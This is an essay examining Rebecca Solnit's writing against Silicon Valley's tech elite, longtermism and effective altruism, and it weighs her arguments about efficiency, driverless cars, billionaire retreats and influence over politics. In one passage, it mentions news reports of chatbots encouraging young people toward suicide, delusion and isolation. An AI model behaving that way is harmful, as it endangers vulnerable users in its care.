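# Rebecca Solnit's critique of longtermism, effective altruism and techno-utopianism

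## Solnit's essays and the beliefs they attack

Rebecca Solnit, an American essayist and historian, has criticized Silicon Valley's tech elite since 2013 and extended that criticism to artificial intelligence in 2026. The tech elite are the founders, chief executives and investors who control the large technology companies. Three beliefs have followers among them, and critics tend to treat the three as one. Techno-utopianism is the belief that new technology, left to its makers, will solve humanity's main problems. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Solnit's criticism applies in places to all three, but she does not present it as an argument with a philosophy. Her main essay, published in February 2024, does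 not contain the terms "longtermism" or "effective altruism".

Solnit has lived in San Francisco since 1980 and has worked as an independent writer since 1988. Of her more than 25 books, *River of Shadows* (2003) is the closest to this subject. It is about the photographer Eadweard Muybridge and what she calls the technological Wild West, and it won the National Book Critics Circle Award for criticism and a prize from the Society for the History of Technology. Muybridge photographed galloping horses for the railway magnate Leland Stanford. In her 2024 essay, Solnit traces Silicon Valley to the university Stanford founded on his horse ranch in 1885. She also wrote about the dot-com boom while it was happening, in *Hollow City* (2000), which covers rents and evictions in San Francisco.

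Her other books relate less directly to the argument. *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009) is a history of how people help one another in disasters, and *Hope in the Dark* (2004) is an activist's defence of activism. Her 2026 biography for the San Francisco festival Litquake lists her as a board member of two climate groups, Oil Change International and Third Act. That background helps to explain why she wrote first about the gas turbines when she turned to AI.

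Solnit starts her essays with something she has seen from a bicycle or in a restaurant queue, adds facts from newspapers and official reports, and moves to a general judgement about how people live now. This method works well for spotting changes that nobody has measured, but less well for showing how common they are or what caused them.

### The texts, 2013 to 2026

Solnit's earliest pieces appeared in the London Review of Books, a British literary journal. The first, on 7 February 2013, was about the well-paid tech workers then moving into San Francisco, whose employers drove them to work in private coaches known locally as Google buses. A year later one such worker, Christian Nicholson, complained that she had compared people like him to insects, aliens, Prussian invaders and German tourists within a few paragraphs. Her diary of 29 August 2013 was about communication. Borrowing Virginia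 Woolf's joke about December 1910, she dated a change in human character to around June 1995, and she blamed the internet and the mobile phone for breaking up people's time and attention. The third piece, on 20 February 2014, opens with a blockade of a Google bus and a Facebook bus, then discusses evictions, housing costs and the tech industry's origins in military contracts.

Solnit then didn't write about the subject for years, at least in the London Review of Books. The journal's contributor page, *Rebecca Solnit*, lists only two items from the start of 2017 until February 2024, an essay on Hillary Clinton's defeat and a letter. She returned to the subject on 8 February 2024 with "In the Shadow of Silicon Valley", a long account of what the tech industry and its billionaires had done to her city. The essay opens with driverless cars and ends with a private plan to build a new town on farmland.

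The Guardian published a long read by Solnit on 29 January 2026 about what people give up when they uncritically accept what AI offers. The Italian weekly Internazionale ran it in March as *Cosa ci toglie la tecnologia e come riprendercelo* ("What technology takes from us and how to take it back"). Solnit writes in the essay that it is not about AI as such. The newsletter Dense Discovery noted that it came out in time for the launch of her latest book, *The Beginning Comes After the End: Notes on a World of Change*.

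Her later writing on AI has appeared mostly in her newsletter, *Meditations in an Emergency*. *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, published on 19 September 2026, responds to the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had warned that the industry was gambling with human lives. Solnit replied that the industry's data centres were already wrecking the climate. On 9 October she reissued the diary of August 2013 as *We're Breaking Up*, with a note calling it "only too timely in 2026". In *Tech Kings vs. No Kings*, published on 19 November, the day she gives for Anthropic's stock-market flotation, she accuses Silicon Valley's upper ranks of wanting to rule without answering to anyone.

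In 2013 and 2014, Solnit wrote mostly about companies and their employees. By 2024 she was naming individual billionaires and listing what they had bought, and by late 2026 her subject had become what she calls a near-merger between Silicon Valley and the Trump administration.

### Three beliefs that differ

Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded effective altruism around 2010. Its adherents describe it as a project of using evidence and careful reasoning to find the best ways of helping others, and then acting on the findings. An effective altruist donor compares what the same sum would achieve if spent on, say, malaria nets or guide dogs, and pays for whichever does more good. The philosopher Alice Crary, a severe critic of the movement, describes it in much the same way in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. According to Crary, the movement concentrated at first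 on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms, and its affiliated groups came to direct more than $400 million a year.

Longtermism grew out of that movement. The phrase "a key moral priority of our time" comes from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Longtermists rest their case on three premises, which *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* (2023) summarizes: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and people alive now can make their lives better or worse. Few people would disagree with the premises in this form, and the same article opens with the puzzle of what to call someone who is not a longtermist. The disagreement is over the word "key", or how far the claims of people who may live in thousands of years should compete with those of people alive today. On that question, longtermists rely heavily on calculations of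 how many people could live in the future.

Hardly anyone calls themselves a techno-utopian. The closest thing to a creed written by a believer is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Andreessen argues that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology has caused, and that free markets are the way to get it.

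A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities but thinks the year 3000 is unknowable is an effective altruist and not a longtermist. The beliefs can also conflict, as they do over AI. Many longtermists worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Some consider superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, the gravest of these risks, which gives them a strong reason to want AI development slowed. Andreessen wants it to go faster. He argues in the manifesto that any slowing of AI will cost lives that AI would have saved, and he lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology.

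Critics have reasons for grouping these beliefs together. In 2023, the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks, including effective altruism and longtermism, which they argue share traditions and assumptions. Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026) lists all seven. Asher Kessler, writing in the *International Journal of Communication* in 2024, describes longtermism as a combination of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work, effective altruism and Silicon Valley's own discourse. Approval has also gone both ways. Elon Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy", and The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* treats his endorsement as the best clue to the doctrine's purpose.

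Movements with shared origins do not necessarily share aims, though, and by 2026 the grouping was becoming somewhat harder to defend. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Mathur reports that a few weeks earlier, an X account linked to the US Department of War had posted a picture of President Trump with the caption that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". One social media post is weak evidence, but if Solnit is right that the tech elite and the administration have nearly merged, effective altruism can hardly be the belief that unites them.

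### Which of them Solnit names

The terms "longtermism" and "effective altruism" do not appear in Solnit's essays of August 2013, February 2014 or February 2024. Their absence from the first two means little, since effective altruism was then small and little known outside the movement. But by February 2024, MacAskill's book had been widely reviewed, and the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been through a highly publicized fraud trial. Solnit has written a great deal and may well have used either term in passing elsewhere, but she could have addressed the doctrines in the 2024 essay, her fullest statement of the case, and did not.

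Solnit's treatment of three men in that essay shows how she works. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bankman-Fried had lunch in 2012 with MacAskill, who became his moral adviser. Solnit mentions Bankman-Fried as a crypto mogul who misappropriated $8.6 billion of his clients' money, and puts him next to Elizabeth Holmes, who raised $700 million for a medical device that did not exist. Musk, who admires *What We Owe the Future*, appears as the buyer of Twitter and the owner of satellites that an army at war depends on. Andreessen had published his manifesto less than four months before the essay, but Solnit ignores it and instead quotes a 2022 email in which he and his wife demanded that their wealthy home town drop its plans for multi-family housing. She also gives the price of his Malibu compound, $177 million.

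Solnit attacks what rich men do more than what philosophers argue. The clearest exception is her treatment of Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Her essay includes his 2009 statement that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, along with his protest against "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". The second remark belongs to transhumanism, the aim of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Solnit does not use that word, and she attributes the belief to such men's apparent desire to go on consuming an outsize share of the world's resources indefinitely.

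Techno-utopianism is the only one of the three beliefs that Solnit plainly attacks, though she doesn't name it. Near the end of the 2024 essay, she accuses the billionaires of producing many kinds of dystopia while promising "a glorious utopia" for which everyone should admire them. A reader, Avital Balwit, wrote in to object that Solnit had concluded that Silicon Valley's "techno-optimism" was bankrupt. The word was Balwit's, but the description is fair. In November 2026, Solnit described the future promised in Anthropic's prospectus as "a sort of fantasy utopia". In both places she treats the promise as a sales pitch and spends little time on whether the people making it believe it.

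The names she does give to what she opposes are political. In 2014 she wrote of the tech world's "kings" and "lords" and their "hyperlibertarian" language. In 2024 she saw a return to "a kind of feudalism", and in the November 2026 newsletter she says that feudalism is popular at the top of Silicon Valley. She also mentions "the network state", a scheme for online communities to acquire territory and gain recognition as countries, which she attributes to a devout belief in inequality.

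In the Guardian essay, Solnit also calls the belief she attacks "the tyranny of the quantifiable", a phrase she credits to the environmental writer Chip Ward. Her complaint is about companies that treat convenience, efficiency, productivity and profit as the only measures of a life. She writes about picking blackberries, about a gardener working out the absurd cost per kilo of home-grown tomatoes, and about a touchscreen that makes it harder to order a cup of chai. Effective altruists also quantify, but those who count deaths prevented per dollar are measuring something else. A critic would need a further argument to apply Solnit's objection to them, and she does not make one in this essay.

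Torres, by contrast, attacks effective altruism and longtermism by name in *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), a conversation with the editor of Current Affairs published in that magazine. On 18 September 2026, the day before Solnit's newsletter about Coxon, Torres called effective altruism a dangerous cult, described Anthropic as basically part of that movement, and warned that the company's flotation would pour billions of dollars into the cause. When Solnit wrote about the flotation two months later, she began with the prospectus and the carbon emissions of data centres.

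Showing that MacAskill's premises are sound would not excuse Andreessen's email or Musk's use of his satellites. A convinced longtermist could also accept nearly everything Solnit reports about either man, because their behaviour does not show that the premises are false. She challenges the philosophy most directly in her September 2026 newsletter, where she agrees with her climate colleagues that people should look at the destruction happening now rather than ahead to potential dangers. Longtermists have a reply to this claim about priorities.

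## Efficiency, human contact and driverless cars

Much of Solnit's case against techno-utopian promises is about everyday errands. She argues that when companies judge life by efficiency and profit, people stop considering whatever those measures leave out. They then spend less time in shops, on streets and among strangers, and lose practice in dealing with one another. She thinks this weakens democracy, which depends on some ease with people unlike oneself. In 2026 she added that the industry, having discouraged contact, now discourages thinking. Someone could accept the early steps of this argument and reject the later ones, for which she offers less evidence.

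### The tyranny of the quantifiable

Solnit was using Chip Ward's phrase well before she wrote about AI. The Marginalian's *The Difficult Art of Counter-Criticism* (2016) reproduces her explanation of it from an essay on Virginia Woolf. She writes that things people can measure nearly always win out over things they can't, so private profit beats public good and speed beats enjoyment. She blames decision-makers who don't value the subtler things, and also language, because people struggle to value what they can't name.

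Solnit develops this argument in an older Orion Magazine essay that compares driving with walking. A driver can quickly name the benefits of a car: speed, privacy, control and safety. It takes several sentences to explain why the exercise, chance meetings and growing knowledge of the neighbourhood that come from walking matter. Companies make money when people buy cars and fuel, so they have developed a vocabulary for promoting driving, while little exists for promoting walking, which is free. Solnit finds the same imbalance in online bookselling, where customers who know a title can find it in seconds but miss the books they would have come across on the way to the shelf.

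The tomato-grower in the Guardian essay reached his deliberately absurd price by charging for his own labour by the hour as well as for materials. His sum treats those hours as a cost, though they are a large part of why most gardeners garden. Solnit describes this as the difference between doing and having, and says that Silicon Valley's ideology pushes people to do less and have more.

Solnit only needs to show that companies don't count such benefits, not that counting them is impossible. Her argument therefore holds even if, as an economist might reply, the grower could estimate the benefit he left out of his accounts by asking what people would pay for an afternoon's gardening. Some of her own evidence is numerical. In the 2024 London Review of Books essay, she cites the American Booksellers Association's estimate that the shift of spending to Amazon displaced 136,000 shops in 2021 alone.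 The association represents Amazon's competitors, so the figure needs some caution, but it does quantify a loss that she elsewhere calls hard to describe.

### Shops, streets and strangers

While writing the Guardian essay, Solnit went to an Indian restaurant she had used for years and found that customers now ordered on a touchscreen, although someone still stood behind the counter. She helped the next customer, an elderly woman who wanted only a cup of chai, to order. This took much longer than asking for it would have, and neither of them spoke to the staff, who struck Solnit as unhappy. The screen was slower for the customer, so any gain in efficiency went to the restaurant. People who call something efficient often leave unclear whose time it saves, and this example shows that better than Solnit's general statements do.

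Solnit thinks that many small changes of this kind add up. Buying milk or socks used to involve a brief exchange with somebody, and people learned from these exchanges who else lived nearby. She remembers a grocery in her old San Francisco neighbourhood where the owner kept a ledger for elderly customers who paid at the end of the month. People once went to cafés to talk and watch the street, but the cafés filled up with silent laptop users, and some have since removed their chairs. She calls the overall change "the great withdrawal". When she reissued her 2013 diary on communication, she remarked that the bygone things in it were "just more bygone".

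This is one long-time resident's account of one city, and Solnit also names the pandemic, emptied offices and rising housing costs as causes. She says small interactions with strangers seem much more welcome in New Orleans, and even in New York. People in both cities use the same phones and delivery apps, so phones can't explain why San Francisco is more reserved than New York, though they may have made it more reserved than it used to be.

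Solnit allows that isolation may, over time, make people want company. But it may also leave them less able to cope with company, and make them irritable, indifferent or unrealistic about what a relationship should be. She argues that getting through conflict and awkwardness takes practice, and that people who avoid contact get less of it. If she is right, withdrawing from others leads people to withdraw further.

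This step in the argument is the most interesting and the hardest to test. The obvious objection to Solnit is that people like ordering on screens and having dinner left at the door, and nobody forces them to. She can answer that technology taught them to avoid human contact, as she suspects it did with customers who choose a touchscreen to avoid the cashier. But then customers who miss the cashier and customers who are glad to avoid one both support her theory. To tell a learned aversion from an ordinary preference, it would help to know whether people who go back to dealing with a cashier come to like it. Some people surely had good reasons to avoid shop counters long before the internet, such as shyness or rude service.

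Solnit relies on Vivek Murthy for the link between technology and loneliness. Murthy, the US surgeon general when she wrote the 2024 essay, had declared loneliness a crisis and named the internet, smartphones and social media among the causes. His office gives the claim some authority, but a list of causes doesn't show how much each one contributes, and lonely people may go online more because they are already lonely. A trial that randomly assigned people to use a chatbot, or to give up their phones, could separate cause from effect for those people over a few weeks, but it would miss much of what Solnit describes. If half a neighbourhood shops online and the grocer closes, the other half loses the grocer too, so a comparison between the two halves would find no difference.

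Solnit writes that she has long believed democracy depends in part on living alongside strangers and feeling some common bond with them. She adds that the internet has helped people retreat into like-minded groups, some of which exist to hate outsiders. Her view is plausible, and because she says only "in part", the many dictatorships that have had busy streets do not refute it. Her examples fit it only loosely, however. The grocer with the ledger knew his customers well, and trusting a neighbour of twenty years is different from tolerating a stranger with opposite politics. Researchers could study whether a chat at the counter makes anyone more tolerant, but she does not cite any who have.

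### From contact to thinking

In the Guardian essay, Solnit extends the argument to AI, using an advertisement from Cluely, an AI company that promises users they will never think alone again. She thinks the slogan reflects confusion about what thinking is and why anyone would want to do it for themselves. She argues that the companies that told people going out was dangerous and inefficient are now telling them that thinking, creating and communicating are too hard.

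The parallel with the tomatoes is close. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter of condolence gets the letter, but skips the half-hour of working out what the dead person meant to them. Skipping the effort of writing a parking appeal seems worthwhile. Solnit's argument is strongest where the effort was part of the purpose, but to guide anyone's use of AI, it would need a way to tell such cases from drudgery. She says that her target is uncritical acceptance, which leaves room for accepting some of what AI offers.

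In her September 2026 newsletter, Solnit points to news stories about young people who died by suicide after chatbots had encouraged them or led them into delusion and isolation. These cases are reason enough to demand safeguards, but they don't show how chatbots affect the typical user, who might become more lonely, less lonely, or neither.

### Driverless cars

Solnit's critics have answered her most directly on driverless cars. She objects to the name "autonomous vehicle" because she sees driving as "a co-operative social activity". When walking, cycling or driving, she waves other people on or signals them to wait, and looks for their signals in return. A driverless car has no driver to meet her eye or hear her shout. Firefighters have reported such cars trying to park on their hoses. She writes that the only way to get one to do anything is to contact the company that runs it.

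Her main example is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. By her account, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just struck. In a routine manoeuvre to pull over, it then dragged her twenty feet and stopped on top of her. The car could not detect her, and rescuers had to lift it off. Cruise withdrew its 950 driverless vehicles, while Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, kept its cars on the streets.

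Avital Balwit's letter in the London Review of Books that April compared this accident with the 42,915 deaths from car crashes in the United States in 2021, including 13,384 from drunk driving and 3,522 from distracted driving. Balwit asked how many people human drivers had dragged, and how far, and why that should appal anyone less. She acknowledged that data on driverless cars were limited, with estimates of the deaths they had caused ranging from one to eleven depending on what counted as autonomous, but she thought their death rate per mile was far lower than that of human drivers.

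The data are much better now. Waymo has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. It reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Waymo reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three crashes instead of about 58. With so few events, three more crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%.

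Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but an outside study reached a similar one. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found that Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years, although they did worse in Austin. Both studies cover a limited range of driving. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads, and an older version of Waymo's safety page took its human benchmarks from surface streets, so those benchmarks are a poor guide to freeways.

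Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier, and another had tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to one suspension and a round of fixes. Waymo says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so older miles may be a poor guide to how today's cars perform. He also said that many people work behind the scenes to help the cars when they get stuck.

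These incidents support Solnit better than the Cruise accident does. The cars hit nobody, but they failed to respond properly to road crews who had closed a lane and to officers who were slowing traffic. Responding properly required reading other people, which Solnit said a driverless car could not do. A car can be much safer per mile than a human driver and still be bad at co-operating with people on the road.

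On physical danger, though, the figures are evidence against Solnit's view. If they are even roughly right, a city that banned Waymo's cars and replaced them with human drivers would have more injuries. The figures also show a weakness in her complaint about counting. Solnit worries that what people cannot describe will vanish, and she describes the woman under the Cruise car in detail. But nobody can describe the people who escaped injury because 841 crashes did not happen, and we can know there were such people only by counting.

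Solnit also has objections unrelated to crash rates. She thinks the companies' most likely motive is to keep the money that once paid drivers, and she objects that they used the streets as a laboratory against the wishes of city officials, including the fire chief. She also considers alternatives to cars, rather than only comparing robot drivers with human ones. In the older Orion Magazine essay, she put the yearly death toll from American cars at around fifty thousand and used it as an argument for walking. In another essay, she called driverless cars an attempt to preserve private car use, perhaps even to extend it. Gizmodo's *This Is the Totally Wrong Way to Think About Self-Driving Cars*, a reply from a writer who also wants fewer cars, objects that a city can have both driverless cars and good public transport. That is true, but Waymo's crash data cannot show whether cheap robotaxis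 would draw passengers and money away from buses, which depends on travel habits.

Solnit is least persuasive on disability. She mentions, with evident scepticism, the promise that driverless cars will let disabled people travel without relying on others. Jan Grue, writing to the London Review of Books from Oslo, took her side and asked who would fasten the straps that secure a wheelchair. He argued that designers have a non-disabled customer in mind, and that the dream of a purely technical solution is a way to escape social responsibility for human vulnerability. But Gizmodo describes a federal hearing at which representatives of the American Council of the Blind and the National Federation of the Blind spoke eagerly of driverless cars. A blind passenger who can walk to the kerb needs no straps, and may be tired of asking for lifts. Solnit values dependence on other people because it creates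 ties between them, but dependence can be humiliating for someone who has no choice about it.

### Collective effort

In the Orion essay, Solnit recommends slowness as "an act of resistance", for the sake of what it makes room for. A person can do this alone, but it would not achieve much, since one customer who insists on speaking to the cashier cannot keep the cashier employed. In a more recent New York Times interview, excerpted in Longreads' *Rebecca Solnit Says the Left's Next Hero Is Already Here* (2026), she says that the world mostly changes "through collective effort", and that changing it may be more like caregiving than war. She was asked about political opposition to Donald Trump, so applying her answer to technology goes slightly beyond what she said.

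Solnit explained her reasoning in a conversation with the organizer Kelly Hayes, in *Hope Is Not Naive*. She argued that nobody is self-made, and that even survivalists depend on food, tools and weapons that other people produced. She also argued that despair is easier to cure by acting alongside people who care about the same thing. This view fits her account of the harm, because when a shop closes or a street empties, it affects everyone there, including those who never ordered anything online.

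Solnit's essays give a few examples of what acting together might mean in practice. In Orion, she writes that Europeans chose shorter working hours and longer holidays where Americans chose more possessions. San Francisco sued the state agency that had let driverless-car companies onto its streets. The state imposed the 2026 freeway ban on safety grounds, and Waymo can have it lifted by showing that its cars respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles, whether or not San Franciscans want the cars in their city.

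## Escape, contempt for ordinary people and rule by a few

Solnit thinks the tech elite, who made money from everyone else's withdrawal, have themselves withdrawn the furthest. In her 2024 London Review of Books essay, she lists their gated communities, private jets and private islands and concludes that a segregated life is their ideal. She accuses them of wanting to escape the conditions other people live under, despising those people, and wanting to govern them.

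Solnit sees contempt for ordinary people as the link between wanting to escape society, for example by moving to Mars, and wanting to rule it, down to who prosecutes shoplifters in San Francisco. She writes that vast fortunes and the accompanying "hubris and seclusion" convinced these men that they were magnificent at everything, including remaking society. On this account, people who rarely meet others find it easy to think badly of them, and then to make decisions on their behalf. Private islands and private cities also put their owners beyond the reach of anyone who might object.

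This theory is about the minds of a few dozen people, and as far as Solnit knows, she has never seen any of them. She has to infer what they think from their houses, posts, emails and donations, some of which are better evidence than others.

### Islands, bunkers and Mars

Thiel's 2009 essay is Solnit's best evidence for the first charge. She quotes his line about freedom and democracy and adds that he didn't choose democracy. She doesn't quote the passage where Thiel himself describes the project as an escape. He urges his fellow libertarians to look for an escape from politics, and considers cyberspace, outer space and the oceans as places to find one. At the time, he was backing seasteading, the building of artificial islands beyond any government's control.

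The network state, proposed by the investor Balaji Srinivasan, is a later version of the idea. The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* treats it and seasteading as a single "escape doctrine", and says that both borrow from the economist Albert Hirschman. Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a failing institution by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. A defender of the network state would say that exit is the gentler response, since a community that people join and leave by choice forces nothing on anyone. Solnit doesn't consider this defence when she attributes the scheme to a belief in inequality. Instead of guessing at motives, she could make a stronger case from Hirschman's own worry that the people quickest to leave are often those whose complaints would have counted most. A city that loses its richest residents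 also loses their taxes.

The houses are harder to interpret, because rich people have always bought secluded homes and doing so doesn't by itself show a fear of social collapse. Zuckerberg's compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai covers 1,400 acres and includes several mansions, treehouses and an underground bunker. Its builders had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and a long wall hides the sea from outsiders. Zuckerberg has since described the bunker as something like a basement or hurricane shelter. Solnit also mentions Thiel's failed attempt to build a "post-apocalyptic bunker" in New Zealand. The plans were for a luxury lodge, and the local council rejected them in 2022 because of the effect on the landscape.

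In an interview carried by WGBH (2025), the journalist Evan Osnos described a Silicon Valley subculture that was spending growing sums on bunkers and getaway plans, in a place known for its optimism. He called this "gilded despair", and thought these people had built technologies that might slip out of their control and cause disorder that endangered them. *Why Billionaires Are Obsessed With the Apocalypse* (Pollen, 2024) retells an account by the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, whose book *Survival of the Richest* is the best-known treatment of the subject. A small group of billionaires asked Rushkoff how they could keep their armed guards loyal after a catastrophe. The options included using disciplinary collars and withholding food.

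Rushkoff attributes such plans to "the Mindset", which puts technological progress above human interests and which he traces to the Enlightenment. Solnit has no comparable theory, which leaves her less open to criticism. A reviewer for The Conversation complained that Rushkoff implicated three well-known scientists by noting that they had flown on Jeffrey Epstein's plane, although none of them was a tech billionaire and Epstein was not preparing for society's collapse. Solnit names particular owners and properties. She suitably hedges her general remark that tech billionaires "often seem" keener to survive the apocalypse than to prevent it.

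Her treatment of Mars and immortality is thinner. Musk says he wants to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth, which is a different aim from saving himself. Solnit's most interesting comment on Mars, made in her conversation with Hayes, was that the science fiction writers she read as a child found it easier to imagine living there than to imagine women as equals, and that this is why men like Musk enjoy them. Thiel hopes to avoid death, and most people would take a drug that slowed ageing. Such a drug would be a political problem if only the rich could afford it, or if the powerful never died and so never gave up their positions. Solnit hints at the first problem but doesn't develop either.

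### Wealth as virtue

Solnit bases her second charge on the claim that people who equate their wealth with virtue tend to equate poverty with vice. Her main example is the death of Bob Lee, a well-known tech executive who was stabbed on a San Francisco street early on 4 April 2023. Musk posted that violent criminals in the city often went free immediately. The investor Matt Ocko said that Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, had Lee's blood on his hands, although Boudin had left office nine months earlier. The police then arrested Nima Momeni, a tech entrepreneur who had been with Lee that evening.

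When Solnit wrote her essay, Momeni's lawyers were suggesting that the killer might be a homeless man sleeping nearby. At his trial Momeni claimed self-defence instead, and in December 2024 a jury convicted him of second-degree murder. Solnit was right about the case. Two angry posts can't show what a whole class of people believes, and a wrong guess about an unsolved killing isn't contempt in itself. But both men blamed the city's leniency before anyone knew who the killer was, which suggests they already had a culprit in mind.

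Solnit reads more into Andreessen's email about apartments in Atherton than it contains. She says he and his wife thought of people who live in apartments as "scum". In the email, he complains about home values, noise and traffic, as opponents of new housing do almost everywhere, although few of them live in a town as expensive as Atherton, where the median home costs $7.9 million. The email is better evidence of a double standard, because Andreessen had complained in his 2020 essay *It's Time to Build* that American cities were not building enough housing.

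Solnit cites votes and donations on homelessness as evidence of billionaires' contempt for the poor. The investor Ron Conway was a driving force behind a 2010 ordinance against sitting on San Francisco's pavements. In 2016 he and another billionaire, William Oberndorf, funded a ballot measure to outlaw tent encampments. She acknowledges that Marc Benioff, the founder of Salesforce, has been kinder, giving $30 million to study homelessness. But San Francisco's voters passed both the 2010 ordinance and the 2016 measure. Unless a majority in this famously liberal city shared the billionaires' contempt, people can support such measures for other reasons, and the billionaires may have had other reasons too.

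### Ordinary people in disasters

Those votes are awkward for Solnit because she thinks well of most people. In *Who Cares?*, Solnit (2026) writes that human nature ranges from the heroic to the monstrous, but that the monsters are "a powerful minority". She had set out the evidence for this view in *A Paradise Built in Hell*, drawing on sociologists who had studied disasters since the 1950s and found that mass panic is rare. One of them, Lee Clarke, contrasts films in which people climb over friends and family to save themselves with real emergencies, in which people may risk their lives to help others. Clarke blames officials as well as Hollywood for perpetuating the myth of panic.

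The book uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. *The Real 9/11* (Solnit, 2026), a revised essay based on the book, describes hundreds of thousands of people leaving the towers and the surrounding area, mostly calmly and with help from those around them. Solnit writes that an improvised fleet of ferries, pleasure boats and a historic fireboat took 300,000 to 500,000 people off lower Manhattan in a few hours. One young man she describes slowed down as he ran from the dust cloud so that he wouldn't lose his colleagues.

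Clarke and his colleague Caron Chess coined the term "elite panic" to help explain why the authorities so often expect the public to panic when it rarely does. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) describes three possibilities: elites may fear that the public will panic, cause it to panic, or panic themselves. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", but other people who use the term "elite panic" tend to leave out that caution.

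Solnit returns most often to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Reports of mass violence by the people stranded there spread quickly. She told an interviewer, quoted in The New Inquiry's *devouring babies raw and tearing up grandmothers with our bare hands*, that the rumours were false but that many people never heard the correction. She thinks belief in the rumours led to the cruel failure of the official response. *The Murderers of New Orleans* (Solnit, 2010), an extract from the book, describes how police shot Danny Brumfield, a middle-aged man, in the back in broad daylight a few days after the storm. The idea of elite panic has since reached emergency planners. Fitzpatrick (2022), who works for an ambulance service in New Zealand, studied how the city's leaders affected its residents and recommended ways to reduce it.

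New Orleans also complicates Solnit's view of ordinary people. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Good and the Bad in the Ugly*, a review of her book, describes its most depressing chapter, in which white vigilantes, frightened by exaggerated news reports, killed Black men they took for looters. The vigilantes were middle-aged residents, not officials or billionaires. They were willing to believe the false reports and to shoot, even if Solnit can say that the reports came from people in power.

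Solnit has come close to applying the idea of elite panic to the tech elite. In a 2009 interview excerpted by Boing Boing (2013), she said that elites believe in a "venal, selfish" human nature, which she sometimes suspects is their own, and then discussed how people become very rich. A decade later, in *Ok Billionaire*, she used the phrase "elite panic" for wealthy men's alarm at Elizabeth Warren's presidential campaign, and named Thiel among the billionaires whose money warps politics. She cited the disaster book again when she mocked survivalists to Hayes, but did not say that any of them came from Silicon Valley. Her 2024 essay lists the bunkers but mentions neither the book nor elite panic. Applying the research to men like Zuckerberg would be a reasonable next step, but Solnit does not take it herself.

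A weakness of this step is that disaster researchers mostly study the hours and weeks after a sudden shock, when outside help is on its way. People who buy bunkers are usually imagining a longer crisis with no outside help and not enough food, and good behaviour on a Manhattan pier is little evidence of how people would behave in one. One prepper in Rushkoff's book, who runs a farm designed to survive a collapse, worries less about armed gangs than about a woman with a baby who comes up the drive asking for food. He expects to have to turn away someone who deserves help, and a community that had prepared together might have less need to.

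### The recall and the new city

Solnit's third criticism starts with the recall of Boudin, a reforming district attorney whom conservatives and some tech investors blamed for crime. Solnit reports that the recall campaign raised $7 million, 80% of it in donations of $50,000 or more, including $600,000 from Oberndorf. David Sacks, a former PayPal executive, also donated. Boudin was elected in November 2019 and recalled in June 2022, though Solnit says the recall came shortly after his election.

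About 55% of voters supported recalling San Francisco's district attorney, Chesa Boudin. His appointed successor, Brooke Jenkins, then won elections in 2022 and 2024, which would be surprising if advertising alone had decided the recall. Money probably helped put the recall on the ballot and keep crime in the news. But when Solnit claims that billionaires turned the city's politicians into "puppets", she leaves out the voters, who repeatedly chose what the billionaires wanted.

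Jacob Silverman, who wrote *Gilded Rage*, recalled in an interview with Krugman that Sacks had said the San Francisco recall would be a model for political campaigns elsewhere in the country. Sacks became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency a year after Solnit singled him out in her essay.

Voters have been more of an obstacle in Solano County, north-east of San Francisco. Investors including Andreessen, Laurene Powell Jobs and Reid Hoffman quietly bought 50,000 acres of farmland there, an area larger than San Francisco, for about $800 million. In August 2023 they announced that they wanted to build a city on it. The local congressman accused their company of using "mobster tactics" to make farming families sell. County rules required a public vote before anyone could build on the land. The company, now called California Forever, withdrew its ballot measure in July 2024, and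 in 2025 it turned to nearby Suisun City, a small town that could annex the land without a county-wide vote. Both sides could cite this case, since local democracy stopped the billionaires' first plan and they then looked for a way to proceed without asking the same voters.

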